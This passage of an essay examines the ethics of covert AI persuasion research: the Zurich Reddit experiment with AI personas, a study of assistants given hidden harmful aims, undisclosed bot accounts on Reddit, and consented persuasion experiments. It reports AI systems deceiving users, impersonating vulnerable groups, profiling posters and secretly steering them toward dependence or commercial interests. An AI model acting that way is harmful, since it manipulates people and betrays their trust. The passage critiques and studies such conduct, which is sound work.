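Bystanders are even harder to reach, because someone who read the thread without commenting left no name. The best remedy would probably have been to edit every AI comment to add a notice above the text, where later readers would see it. That was possible only while the accounts and comments still existed, which is another reason to debrief quickly. People who never return to the thread would still miss the notice. Researchers who can't find the people they have misled should be more cautious about what they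 tell them in the first place.

### Hidden incentives and half-hidden bots

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied advice from an assistant that secretly serves somebody else, a type of deception that is difficult to test openly. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns, and then rated the belief again. In some conversations, the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it or promoting a commercial interest. In others, it had a hidden aim of benefiting the user or no hidden aim.

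An ethics board approved the study. Participants consented to the procedures, and the researchers revealed the hidden incentive and the purpose of the research at the end. They also avoided dangerous topics such as self-harm, and they acknowledge that the data may therefore understate manipulation when more is at stake.

The researchers call this "authorized deception". The term usually means that participants agreed beforehand to be misled, as in forewarning, but the ethics statement mentions no such warning. If there was none, only a board authorised the deception. One sentence on the consent form would fix this, and Costello and colleagues showed that effects can still be large when participants are warned about inaccurate information. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other, but the researchers measured them only straight after the conversation. Nobody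 knows whether a participant whom the model had steered towards risky investments changed their mind again when the debriefing explained why.

Even so, everyone in that study knew it was a study. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (Zhong, Phadke and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Reddit itself, with users who had not volunteered. In 2023, the researchers ran five bot accounts that posted 62 replies in two forums where many users reject climate science. A typical reply thanked the poster and asked whether the current speed of sea-level rise might matter. Some also linked to evidence. Both forums' rules permitted bots.

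Zhong and colleagues describe the accounts as transparently labelled, but the label appeared only in each account's profile, which readers see after clicking on its name. The researchers had a model vary the wording so that people would not feel they were dealing with an automated account, and tried to make the experience resemble a conversation with a real member. They call their approach "a middle ground" between openness and full deception, and admit that some users may not have realised they were part of research.

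The label partly mitigates the deception. A suspicious user could find the truth in seconds, which was not possible on r/changemyview, and these bots invented no life stories. But the researchers put the label where few users would look, and wrote the replies so that few would feel a need to check. They also had the bots post for several weeks in gaming forums, whose members had nothing to do with the study, to build up the accounts' reputation. The paper describes no debriefing.

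The climate forum banned several of the accounts, and its moderators did not answer the researchers' questions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the bans may reflect the community's rejection of outside scientific evidence. But a moderator who noticed several accounts promoting the same position in varied wording could have banned them whatever the position was. The researchers had avoided fuller disclosure because these communities distrust scientists, but bots that partly hide their purpose are unlikely to reduce that distrust.

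### The award experiment

The closest successor to the Reddit study began in April 2025, the month the first one became public. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether praise changes how people behave online, and whether it matters if the praise comes from a person or a machine. They ran the experiment on Reddit until January 2026, with approval from the London School of Economics and without asking any of the users for consent.

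The team chose 12 large forums on subjects such as books, science, saving money and travel, and left out those about politics and mental health. Every half hour, software looked for recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users that had drawn little attention. It discarded any on sensitive subjects, first with a list of words and then with GPT-4, and randomly assigned each of the remaining 2,442 to one of nine conditions. In one condition, the team only watched what the user did next. In the other eight, an account sent the user a private message and an award, a one-dollar badge visible to other readers.

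Four of those eight conditions used an account that presented itself as a bot ("I'm a bot, beep boop"), and the other four used one that greeted the user as a fellow "Reddit stranger". The message then gave one of four reasons for the award: clear reasoning, empathy, moral integrity, or luck in that day's lottery.

The awards deceived users in two ways. The "human" accounts were as automated as the bots, though the profile described their owner as "a longtime fan and lurker". The stated reasons were also assigned at random, so a person might be praised for empathy regardless of what they had written. Only the lottery message was close to the truth, so the least deceptive awards were those in which a bot announced a lottery.

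The awards did not make people post more and had few other effects. The honest version seemed to do harm, because people who won a bot's lottery later wrote less than the comparison group and in a less positive tone. People praised by a "human" for moral integrity got slightly more votes on their posts.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Comparing eight kinds of award with the comparison group on nine outcomes gives 72 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects, and the paper reports four. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected figures. They acknowledge that the effect of moral praise disappears under a stricter test.

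A more reliable finding is that recipients were significantly more likely to send a private thank-you to a "human" than to a bot. People respond differently when they believe they are dealing with a person, which supports both the scientific reason for hiding a machine and the moral reason against it. Oda and colleagues conclude that platforms should label automated accounts clearly.

The paper acknowledges the lack of consent and describes the false identities and reasons as "a mild form of deception". It adds that collecting more data would be ethically problematic, because the awards seem to benefit nobody. Six months into the experiment, Reddit shadow-banned two of the "human" accounts, hiding their activity without notice, but the others continued.

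The debriefing is the weakest part. When the study is published, the team plans to describe it in a post on r/all, with a list of the accounts. It considers individual messages unworkable because users see so much content that they are unlikely to remember an award. But the team had already sent each recipient a private message and could have sent a second one quoting the first. Some recipients had written back, so the award had made an impression on them. r/all also collects popular posts from across the site, so a post reaches its readers only if it first becomes popular elsewhere. The paper appeared about six months after data collection ended. If the APA's deadline for explaining a deception applied, it would have passed by then.

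### What separates the two Reddit experiments

The two experiments appear similar in design and size. Both used automated accounts that posed as people on a site that objects to this, and neither gave users a chance to refuse. About 1,085 of the awards came from "human" accounts, and the Zurich team commented on 1,061 posts.

The biggest difference between the two studies is what people came to believe. A user who received an award falsely believed that a stranger had liked their advice on saving money. Discovering the truth may be a little embarrassing, but the false belief doesn't support any opinion about abuse, race or immigration. "Longtime fan and lurker" is also an invented biography, but it wouldn't change anyone's mind about anything important. Unlike the Zurich team, the London team filtered out sensitive subjects and did not try to infer anyone's ethnicity or politics.

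The award experiment was more intrusive in one respect, because the team downloaded private thank-you messages and used them as data. Unlike posts on r/changemyview, which are public, these messages were meant only for the recipient, whom the senders believed to be a person.

The deception was also less necessary than it looks. Research assistants could have run the "human" accounts and praised only posts that deserved it. If they had spent two minutes reading each post and found one in three worth an award, giving 1,085 awards would have taken about 110 hours. To compare the reasons fairly, they could have picked posts that deserved several kinds of praise and chosen at random which kind to mention. Users still would not have known about the study, but everything the accounts told them would have been true.

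If the Reddit study was wrong only because nobody consented, the award experiment was wrong too. Anyone who finds the awards forgivable must think the main wrong in the Reddit study was the invented personas and the seriousness of the beliefs they were meant to change. This second view seems closer to how people reacted, since the personas caused more anger than anything else. It also has the uncomfortable consequence of permitting many secret experiments, as long as the lies in them were small.

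## Harm to individuals, groups and online communities

The University of Zurich's ethics commission told the forum's moderators that the risks of the Reddit study, including trauma, were minimal. It also passed on the researchers' view, quoted by the CMV Mod Team, that the bot "did little harm". In remarks reported by Retraction Watch, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. She denied that it was low risk and said the discussion under the moderators' post showed that it had caused harm.

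The commission and Fiesler were partly talking about different harms. The commission seems to have meant the comments' effect on people who read them, while Fiesler was describing how people felt when they found out about the experiment. That distress belongs in the assessment too, because the researchers always intended to tell the forum and should have considered how people would react. Apparently they hadn't, since a moderator who posts as LucidLeviathan told The Atlantic that the researchers "were rather surprised" by the negative reaction.

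### The case that the risk was small

The researchers argued that one of them had read every comment, that the comments made up a tiny part of the forum's traffic, and that people go there to hear opposing arguments.

The argument about the forum's purpose is sound but limited. Jaidka and Ahmed quote AI comments that defend Costco's chicken and the prospects of American public transport, and neither seems likely to have hurt anyone. Checking the comments by hand was also a real safeguard. It could have stopped a comment that mocked a suicidal poster, for example, and no report mentions one.

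But the check was lax. The Atlantic found an AI account arguing that the "controlled demolition" theory of the 9/11 attacks has some merit, and the moderators listed another that blamed members of a religious group for hundreds of deaths. The reviewer also could not know who would read a comment, and even a politely worded comment about rape can be very painful to some readers.

The AI accounts may have joined around one in ten of the forum's discussions, although they posted only 10 to 15 of its roughly 7,000 daily comments, or one in every 470 to 700. They hardly ever commented twice in the same discussion, and older discussions on the forum averaged 61 comments. If that average still held, 7,000 comments a day would come to about 115 discussions. On this rough estimate, someone who read 50 discussions that winter would have come across about five AI comments.

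A risk that is minimal for each person can also be likely to hurt somebody. Suppose, for illustration, that one discussion in a thousand led to serious distress, perhaps because an abuse survivor read a fake survivor's story and couldn't stop thinking about it. Many ethics committees would accept a 0.1% risk to each poster. But the released archive covers 1,515 discussions, so the chance of at least one such case would be 1 − 0.999¹⁵¹⁵, or about 78%. The university published no estimate of this risk, and there is no sign that anyone had asked the posters how the comments affected them.

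### Who may have been hurt

| Who | Harm on record | Plausible harm that nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Posters | Anger and a sense of violation after the disclosure | Opinions based on false testimony, distress, misplaced confidences |
| Silent readers | None | The same false testimony, without a reply to correct it |
| Groups impersonated | False statements in their name | Less belief in real members of the group |
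| The forum | A broken rule, and extra work for moderators | Lasting loss of trust or participation |
| Other researchers | None beyond worry | Refusals from communities and platforms |
| The research team | Death threats, by its own account | – |

There is some evidence that the experiment distressed users, but it is limited. Users called the experiment "violating" and "very disturbing". Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he had left most other social media because it was toxic, and had valued r/changemyview as "a safe human place". The experiment left him feeling violated, though he thought the researchers meant well. It is unclear how many of the people who complained had received an AI comment.

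Although a changed opinion is not in itself an injury, people who changed their minds because of an invented experience are the most likely to have been harmed, and they may since have repeated the story to others.

Someone may also have confided in one of the accounts. For example, a man might have disclosed his abuse for the first time in reply to an account that claimed the same experience, then learned months later that an AI had written its comments. No published report describes such an exchange, but the archive contains only the AI side of the conversations, so one cannot be ruled out.

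Readers who never replied far outnumbered those who did, but they were less exposed because the comments were not written for them. Sen and colleagues compare studies like this one with medical challenge studies, in which researchers infect healthy volunteers and must keep the infection from spreading to anyone else. On a public forum, nothing keeps a false story from spreading. Jaidka and Ahmed's summary of the archive lists five subreddits, so some comments may have reached forums whose members never heard about the experiment.

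The harm to the groups impersonated is harder to define. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflects actual single Black parents or remixes stereotypes about them. Either way, people draw conclusions about the group from comments that no member wrote. They may then be less likely to believe real members. Some Black men do oppose Black Lives Matter, for example, and the AI that posed as one makes it easier to dismiss them as bots.

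Nobody has published a count of the comments that impersonated members of vulnerable groups. Jaidka and Ahmed found an adopted identity in 657 comments, but their examples include a centrist and someone who works in tech, so the number that impersonated members of vulnerable groups is probably much smaller.

The most serious reported harm to individuals was to the researchers. One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a scholar at the University of Zurich, that the team was receiving "dozens of death threats" and asked him to keep their identity secret for their family's safety. The senders are to blame for the threats, but an ethics committee reviewing a similar study should expect similar threats.

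### Profiling as a separate injury

If the three conditions were about equal in size, the personalisation condition covered roughly 350 posts. For each one, a model guessed five of the poster's personal traits from their posting history.

Profiling is a separate harm because it doesn't depend on what the AI comment said. Even if a profiled poster received an honest, courteous reply and ignored it, somebody would still have a file linking their username to their probable ethnicity and politics. If such a file leaked, an employer or a hostile stranger could use it, and a wrong guess could do as much damage as a right one. No leak is known. The researchers have said that they permanently ended all use of the dataset, but that statement doesn't explicitly promise to delete it. They also learned nothing useful about whether profiling makes AI more persuasive.

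Jaidka and Ahmed report that 46.1% of the comments "targeted" an identity, but this figure is not a measure of profiling. Their examples include comments that mention teenagers or American tourists because the discussion was about them, which a comment can do without using any information about its reader.

Under the American rule on waivers, it mattered whether people could reasonably expect their posts to stay private. But in European law, information about a person is personal data even if it is public, and so is a username that someone could reasonably trace to its owner. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal ethnic origin or political opinions, but not to age, gender or location.

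This protection extends to inferences. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data are protected even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. The case concerned officials' published declarations of interests, which named their partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A model's guess at someone's ethnicity from a regional phrase could therefore be protected, even if wrong.

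One exception in the GDPR lets researchers use sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves. This probably covers a user who wrote "as a Black woman", but not one whose ethnicity a model inferred from scattered hints. Another exception allows research that has a basis in EU or national law, if it is proportionate and has safeguards. Researchers can also delay telling people about the research if telling them sooner would seriously impair the study, but they would still have to show why they needed each trait.

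The GDPR applies to organisations outside the EU, including Swiss ones, if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Profiling Reddit users to learn what persuades them plausibly counts as monitoring. The team's own guesses about users' locations would have shown which users were likely to be covered.

Swiss federal law also classes political views and ethnic origin as sensitive. It has looser rules for information that people have published themselves, and it allows private researchers to use personal data for purposes that don't concern particular individuals, provided they anonymise the data as soon as they can and identify nobody in the results. A study of how political views vary with age would easily qualify. The Zurich team's study is a harder case because its results were statistical, but the team used each profile to write to the person it described.

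That federal law covers private persons and federal bodies. The University of Zurich is a cantonal institution, so it comes under the canton's data protection law. This helps explain why, according to Swissinfo, the cantonal commissioner, Dominika Blonski, had to find out who ran the study before pursuing her concern about the profiling.

### Whether the forum lost its members' trust

Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, thought the study mainly harmed the forum. According to Retraction Watch, she asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and, if not, whether the community could serve its purpose.

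Covert AI comments can harm even people who never read one, because community members who learn about them may start to doubt everyone's comments. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for people who support each other online with mental health problems, calls this kind of doubt an "authorship spillover effect". Its participants expected that if such tools became common, people would begin to doubt replies written entirely by humans. This was a prediction, and the study did not observe how a community reacted.

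Nobody seems to have published measurements of trust or participation on r/changemyview before and after April 2025. Evidence from elsewhere on Reddit is mixed. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed r/RealOrAI, a forum where users guess whether images and videos are genuine. The odds that users would mistake real material for AI rose by about 16% a month. They also got somewhat better at recognising AI material, as one would expect if they were just calling more things fake.

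By contrast, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that people kept going to Reddit for information. It also tested 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found no sign that machine-written text had increased faster in information-focused forums than in others. People may therefore keep using a site while becoming more suspicious of it. Neither study examined the effect of the Zurich experiment.

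A fair test would have to separate the experiment's effect from the general rise in suspicion of bots. Suppose that accusations of being a bot rose from 2% to 5% of comments on r/changemyview after the disclosure, and from 2% to 4% on similar forums. Only one of the three percentage points could then be attributed to the experiment. The old comments are public, so someone could still run this test.

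Another reader of Retraction Watch doubted that a loss of trust would be a harm, arguing that the trust was misplaced to begin with. The objection has some merit, because if other people were already running hidden AI accounts on the forum, members who became warier after the disclosure were better informed. But people there put effort into answering strangers because they expect a person to read the answer. If they stop expecting that, the forum gets worse, even if they are right to stop. The researchers also gave members a reason to doubt other accounts but no way to tell which ones to doubt.

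### The flawed Linux patches

An earlier, similar experiment did documented damage to the Linux project. Developers maintain the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by reviewing small changes called patches, which anyone can send. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to show that a contributor could hide a new flaw in a patch that appears to fix a minor one. They sent several such patches from anonymous email addresses in August 2020, though Sen and colleagues date the episode to 2021, when the dispute broke out.

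The programme committee of the security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper later traced five patches (IEEE S&P, 2021). The researchers had sent one by accident, and another was valid and went into the kernel. The other three contained bugs. The developers may not have noticed the bugs, but they rejected all three patches, so no deliberate flaw reached Linux users.

The trouble started on 6 April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, also from the University of Minnesota, posted a faulty patch as part of an unrelated project. Other developers questioned it. LWN, a news site about Linux, quotes the reply from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases: "Your professor is playing around with the review process". He banned the entire university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*.

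The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the April patches were of poor quality but sent in good faith. By then few people were inclined to believe that. Kernel developers reviewed the university's earlier contributions, and a reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the official report thanked 85 developers for this work. The researchers apologised in an open letter, which said that 190 of the patches under review had fixed real bugs. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* (2021) reports that Kroah-Hartman would not accept the apology until the university took the steps the Linux Foundation had demanded.

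A handful of fake contributions led reviewers to distrust genuine ones and took up dozens of people's time. It is debatable how much of that lost time was the experimenters' fault. Another LWN reader blamed Kroah-Hartman for dumping the extra work on his colleagues, while others thought that anyone who suspects sabotage has to check. People fear the same spillover on r/changemyview, which is worse off in one respect because nobody can check a stranger's story the way developers can re-examine old code.

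The Linux kernel project has since published *Researcher Guidelines*, which welcome research on its code and public messages but require each developer's explicit agreement before anyone experiments on them. By taking part, developers have agreed to receive "good faith contributions", which doesn't include misleading ones. Much the same limit applies on r/changemyview, where users who invite others to argue with them haven't agreed to be misled.

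The university's review board had received too little detail about the study and decided that it was not research on human subjects. The conference committee never agreed on whether it was, but had "no doubt" that the researchers had violated the autonomy of people affected indirectly. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it, and the conference set up an ethics committee that can reject papers regardless of their technical merit.

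### Damage to other researchers

The University of Minnesota ban affected everyone else there who worked on Linux, though they had nothing to do with the experiment. No similar ban is known to have followed the Reddit study, but other researchers worried about one. Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, was among those who told The Atlantic that the uproar could hamper scholars who study AI's influence by ordinary methods.

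The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, says there is "no question" that the experiment was unethical. It argues that the researchers failed the people whom AI may have manipulated, the marginalised groups it impersonated, the forum, and other researchers, who depend on public trust in science.

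The Coalition also explains how one team's misconduct could hurt other researchers. After the Facebook experiment and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, companies cited fears of unethical research when they restricted independent studies and threatened scientists. They continued to experiment on their own users. The Coalition believes companies use such scandals as an excuse. If so, the Reddit study gave them another excuse, though they might have restricted research anyway.

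There is little evidence so far that this has happened. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, which made Jaidka and Ahmed's work possible. Oda and colleagues report that Reddit has since removed the function that let outside software give awards, but they do not link the change to the Zurich experiment.

The academic critics are also fewer than the number of statements suggests. Gilbert spoke for herself and co-wrote the Coalition's statement with Michael Zimmer, who wrote a third piece with Fiesler and Vitak (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025) in *The Ethics of Consent*. Their agreement therefore counts for less than agreement among strangers would, though they specialize in exactly this kind of research. Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer note that researchers in their field had already been examining the use of bots in field experiments and the difficulty of debriefing large groups,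 so the Zurich team could have sought advice.

### Who can refuse for a forum

The CMV Mod Team wrote that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals", and asked the university to require moderators' permission for any study that interacts with users. This assumes that a forum can be wronged as a whole and that its moderators can speak for it.

The Zurich team broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, overriding a decision that belonged to all the members together. A poster who welcomed secret AI replies could have agreed to be deceived, but she couldn't have lifted the ban, because the other members relied on it too. A forum has no feelings, so any harm to it may only be harm to its members, but that doesn't settle who has the right to decide whether undisclosed AI is allowed.

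A third Retraction Watch reader, who moderates other sites, compared the experiment to using someone else's business for research, and damaging their relations with customers, because starting your own business would be too hard. The researchers could have opened their own forum with looser rules, but it would probably have attracted few people, which shows how much they relied on other people's unpaid work.

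Moderators represent a forum imperfectly. Those of r/changemyview are unelected volunteers, and a few people cannot know what almost four million want. They can still keep an experiment out of the forum, because refusing takes less authority than consenting. A caretaker can turn a film crew away from a block of flats but can't give it permission to film in the tenants' bedrooms. Likewise, moderators' agreement doesn't replace the consent of the people the researchers want to study.

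Asking moderators for permission is slow, but it can work. For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers wanted a chatbot to talk with users who had posted toxic comments, so they approached the moderators of 58 subreddits. Four moderators were interested and consulted their colleagues, some of them on several forums. Seven forums eventually took part, and the researchers recruited 893 people. The moderators also gave them access to internal records that a covert team could not have obtained. However, the sample included only forums whose moderators like research, and these may differ from other forums.

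A community's veto over research is harder to defend when the community or some of its members harm other people. *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science* (2015) describes a hypothetical forum in which an established group mistreats newcomers and the managers want to learn how to stop it. If the established group could block the research, the people causing the harm would decide whether anyone studied it. A forum that organises harassment would have even less claim to a veto.

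None of this applied to r/changemyview, which was civil and had a clear rule that harmed nobody. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with the community as well as individual consent, and to ban outright the impersonation of identities in debate forums. Consultation need not start afresh for every study. The Coalition points to r/AskHistorians, a Reddit history forum with a standing policy for researchers, who can learn its terms before designing a study there.

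## Realism: which parts of it require secrecy

The Zurich team argued that it needed secrecy because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. But an experiment can be unrealistic for many other reasons. Participants may be on a survey website, paid to read, asked about something they have no stake in, or shown only one side. Researchers can correct most of these faults without hiding the study.

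| Part of realism | Can a study with consent supply it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A natural setting | Yes, on a real forum or on volunteers' own phones | The forum's permission, and bystanders who haven't agreed |
| Unpaid people who came for their own reasons | Partly | A smaller sample, without those who refuse |
| Real stakes | Yes, unless the possible losses are serious | Money |
| Competing messages | Yes | More participants |
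| Not knowing the speaker is an AI | Mostly, if people agree to talk to someone who may be either | Some will be on their guard |
| Not knowing one is being studied | Only at the moment of persuasion, if people agreed long before | Months of waiting, and some lingering suspicion |
| Lasting outcomes | Yes, more easily than a covert study can | People who drop out |

Researchers need secrecy only to study people who would refuse to take part or people who do not know that an experiment exists. Secrecy can make other parts of realism harder to achieve. The Zurich team could not ask posters a month later whether they still held their new opinions, because the question would have exposed the experiment.

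*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a typology of social media research, rates survey experiments low on ecological validity because they leave out the social interaction on a platform and measure what people say rather than what they do. Both problems come from using a questionnaire, and a researcher could fix them while still asking participants for consent.

### What experiments with consent have found

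Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked every participant for consent in the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They could leave after two rounds with full pay but stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes on average, so the fee explains why they took part but not why most of them continued past the second round.

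The study estimated the effect of personalisation far more precisely than the Reddit study did, although the effect sizes aren't directly comparable because the Reddit study measured deltas. Giving a model information about the participant added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. These results don't fully settle how much personalisation helps, because volunteers supplied the personal information themselves, and a profile built from someone's old comments might reveal things they would not volunteer.

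Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. Most AI comments in the Reddit study were single replies, so the covert study may have been less realistic than the chat experiment in this respect, at least as a test of chatbots.

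*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four later experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with a person or an AI. They had consented to the research, but the researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them included four world champions. The table shows how many points out of 100 each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

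| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The Reddit study lacked this kind of comparison, with random assignment and people who were trying hard. The comparison also shows that disguise can make an AI less persuasive. The models normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, which no human typist could do. When the researchers limited them to about the length and speed of the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI that wants to pass as a person in a live chat would have to accept similar limits. On a forum, where nobody expects an instant answer and long comments are normal, disguise reduces an AI's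 persuasiveness much less.

In the charity experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers raised 7 pence more.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one, so being persuaded could lose them money. The researchers told participants beforehand that the partner might be a person or an AI, and that its advice "may or may not be helpful". Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for paid human persuaders. When the advice was wrong, they followed it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Claude's influence weakened over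 the ten questions, while the humans' did not, so a single exchange may overstate how persuasive an AI would be over repeated exchanges with the same person.

The sentence about the partner is a good model for other studies. It is true, it warns people that they may be misled, and it doesn't reveal who is speaking or which answers are wrong.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between AI and human persuaders, and called for studies that follow people over time in real-world conditions. The experiments with debaters and canvassers used newer models, and in September 2026 the researchers asked participants to rate the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4,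 which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable.

The researchers argue that if participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear, the effects would be unlikely to last for months. That is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 may have been real persuasion that faded, or some of them may have reflected politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues found slower decay over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month.

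In all these experiments, each conversation had only one persuader. Researchers can add an opponent without secrecy by randomly assigning people to hear the case for a policy, the case against it, both or neither, although four groups need about twice as many people as two. The ten-month follow-up is a rough substitute for adding an opponent, since by then participants had been exposed to whatever else people were saying about those policies.

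### People who agree to take part

People who volunteer for a study of chatbots may be easier to persuade than people who don't. A referee raised this objection to a 2025 *Nature* study of voters, and the journal's *Peer Review File* includes the exchange. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers had 2,306 Americans talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Preferences moved by about 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later.

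The referee wrote that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. The researchers largely agreed. They added to the paper that people who choose to join studies involving AI may show larger effects, and that getting an opponent's supporters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge. Their data gave the objection some support, because participants who trusted AI more were also persuaded more, but the effect was still significant among those who trusted it little.

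The objection is partly about how many people would have the conversation and partly about how they would respond to it. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, but only one in fifty of those a campaign contacts will have it. The average effect on everyone contacted is then 0.2 points. The experiment that found 10 points correctly measured the effect on people who agree to talk, but it didn't measure how many would agree. Researchers can estimate that share from campaigns' own response rates, or by letting volunteers skip the chat without losing pay and counting how many do.

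It is harder to find out whether people who refuse to take part would respond differently once they were talking, and secrecy has a real advantage here. But the Reddit study had its own selection problem, because r/changemyview attracts people who are open to changing their minds. For a study of persuasion, that may be a worse bias than the one secrecy avoided, which comes from sampling only people willing to be studied.

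The voter study also shows a limit on how real the stakes can be that has little to do with consent. The researchers told participants the truth before election day to avoid affecting the vote, so they could measure only what people said they would do. A covert experiment could have measured actual votes only by risking changing them, and that risk would be harder to justify with people who had not volunteered.

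### Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

An "AI" label seems to make little difference when people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, one saw a prominent AI label, and one saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to conceal its persuasive goal.

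| What participants saw | Average change, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

In every group, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people mistake an AI for a person.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. Those who thought a human expert was the author moved about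 1 point more than those who thought it was an AI, with an interval from 0.8 points less to 2.9 points more. The false belief may have had no effect, and a large effect is unlikely.

These messages were short and full of evidence, on subjects few people have strong views about. Gallegos and colleagues expect an AI label to do more damage to messages that sound personal. Goel's experiment, described earlier, also found that people were more easily persuaded when they believed they were talking to a human expert. So the speaker's identity probably matters little when readers can judge an argument for themselves, but a lot when they have to take the speaker's word. A study of arguments alone would then lose little by revealing the AI, while a study in which the AI poses as a survivor or veteran would lose nearly everything, though those deceptions are also the hardest to justify.

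The halved effect in the third group is a bigger problem for consent forms. Telling participants on the form that "this chatbot will try to change your mind" might greatly reduce the effect the researcher wants to measure. It is unclear how much of the drop came from learning the chatbot's aim and how much from learning that it was instructed to hide that aim. A researcher can avoid the problem by concealing only the study's purpose until the debriefing, as the car-ban researcher did with her volunteers.

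Full disclosure is sometimes more realistic than secrecy. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people who deal directly with a chatbot know it is an AI. Researchers studying how a law-abiding campaign's chatbot would perform should therefore use one that identifies itself, since hiding the AI is realistic only for studying persuaders who would also hide it.

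### Whether it matters that people know about the study

None of these experiments isolated the effect of people knowing they are being studied, and such tests are rare in other fields too. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of research in which people choose between options described to them, quotes an earlier assessment that few studies check the results against the choices of people who don't know they are in an experiment. Most evidence therefore comes from comparing laboratory or survey results with field results.

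Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the lab and in the field. They found a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the effects ranked in exactly the same order in both settings. A later *Errata* corrected six claims in the article but left that figure unchanged. Greg Mitchell, a social psychologist, examined 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?*, agreement was high overall but varied greatly between research areas, and was closest by far in research on workplaces.

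A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of effects. Suppose three messages move people by 12, 8 and 4 points in a survey, and by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points in a real campaign. The rank correlation is perfect, even though the survey exaggerated every effect twentyfold. A researcher could trust the survey to show which message works best, but not whether any of them could swing an election.

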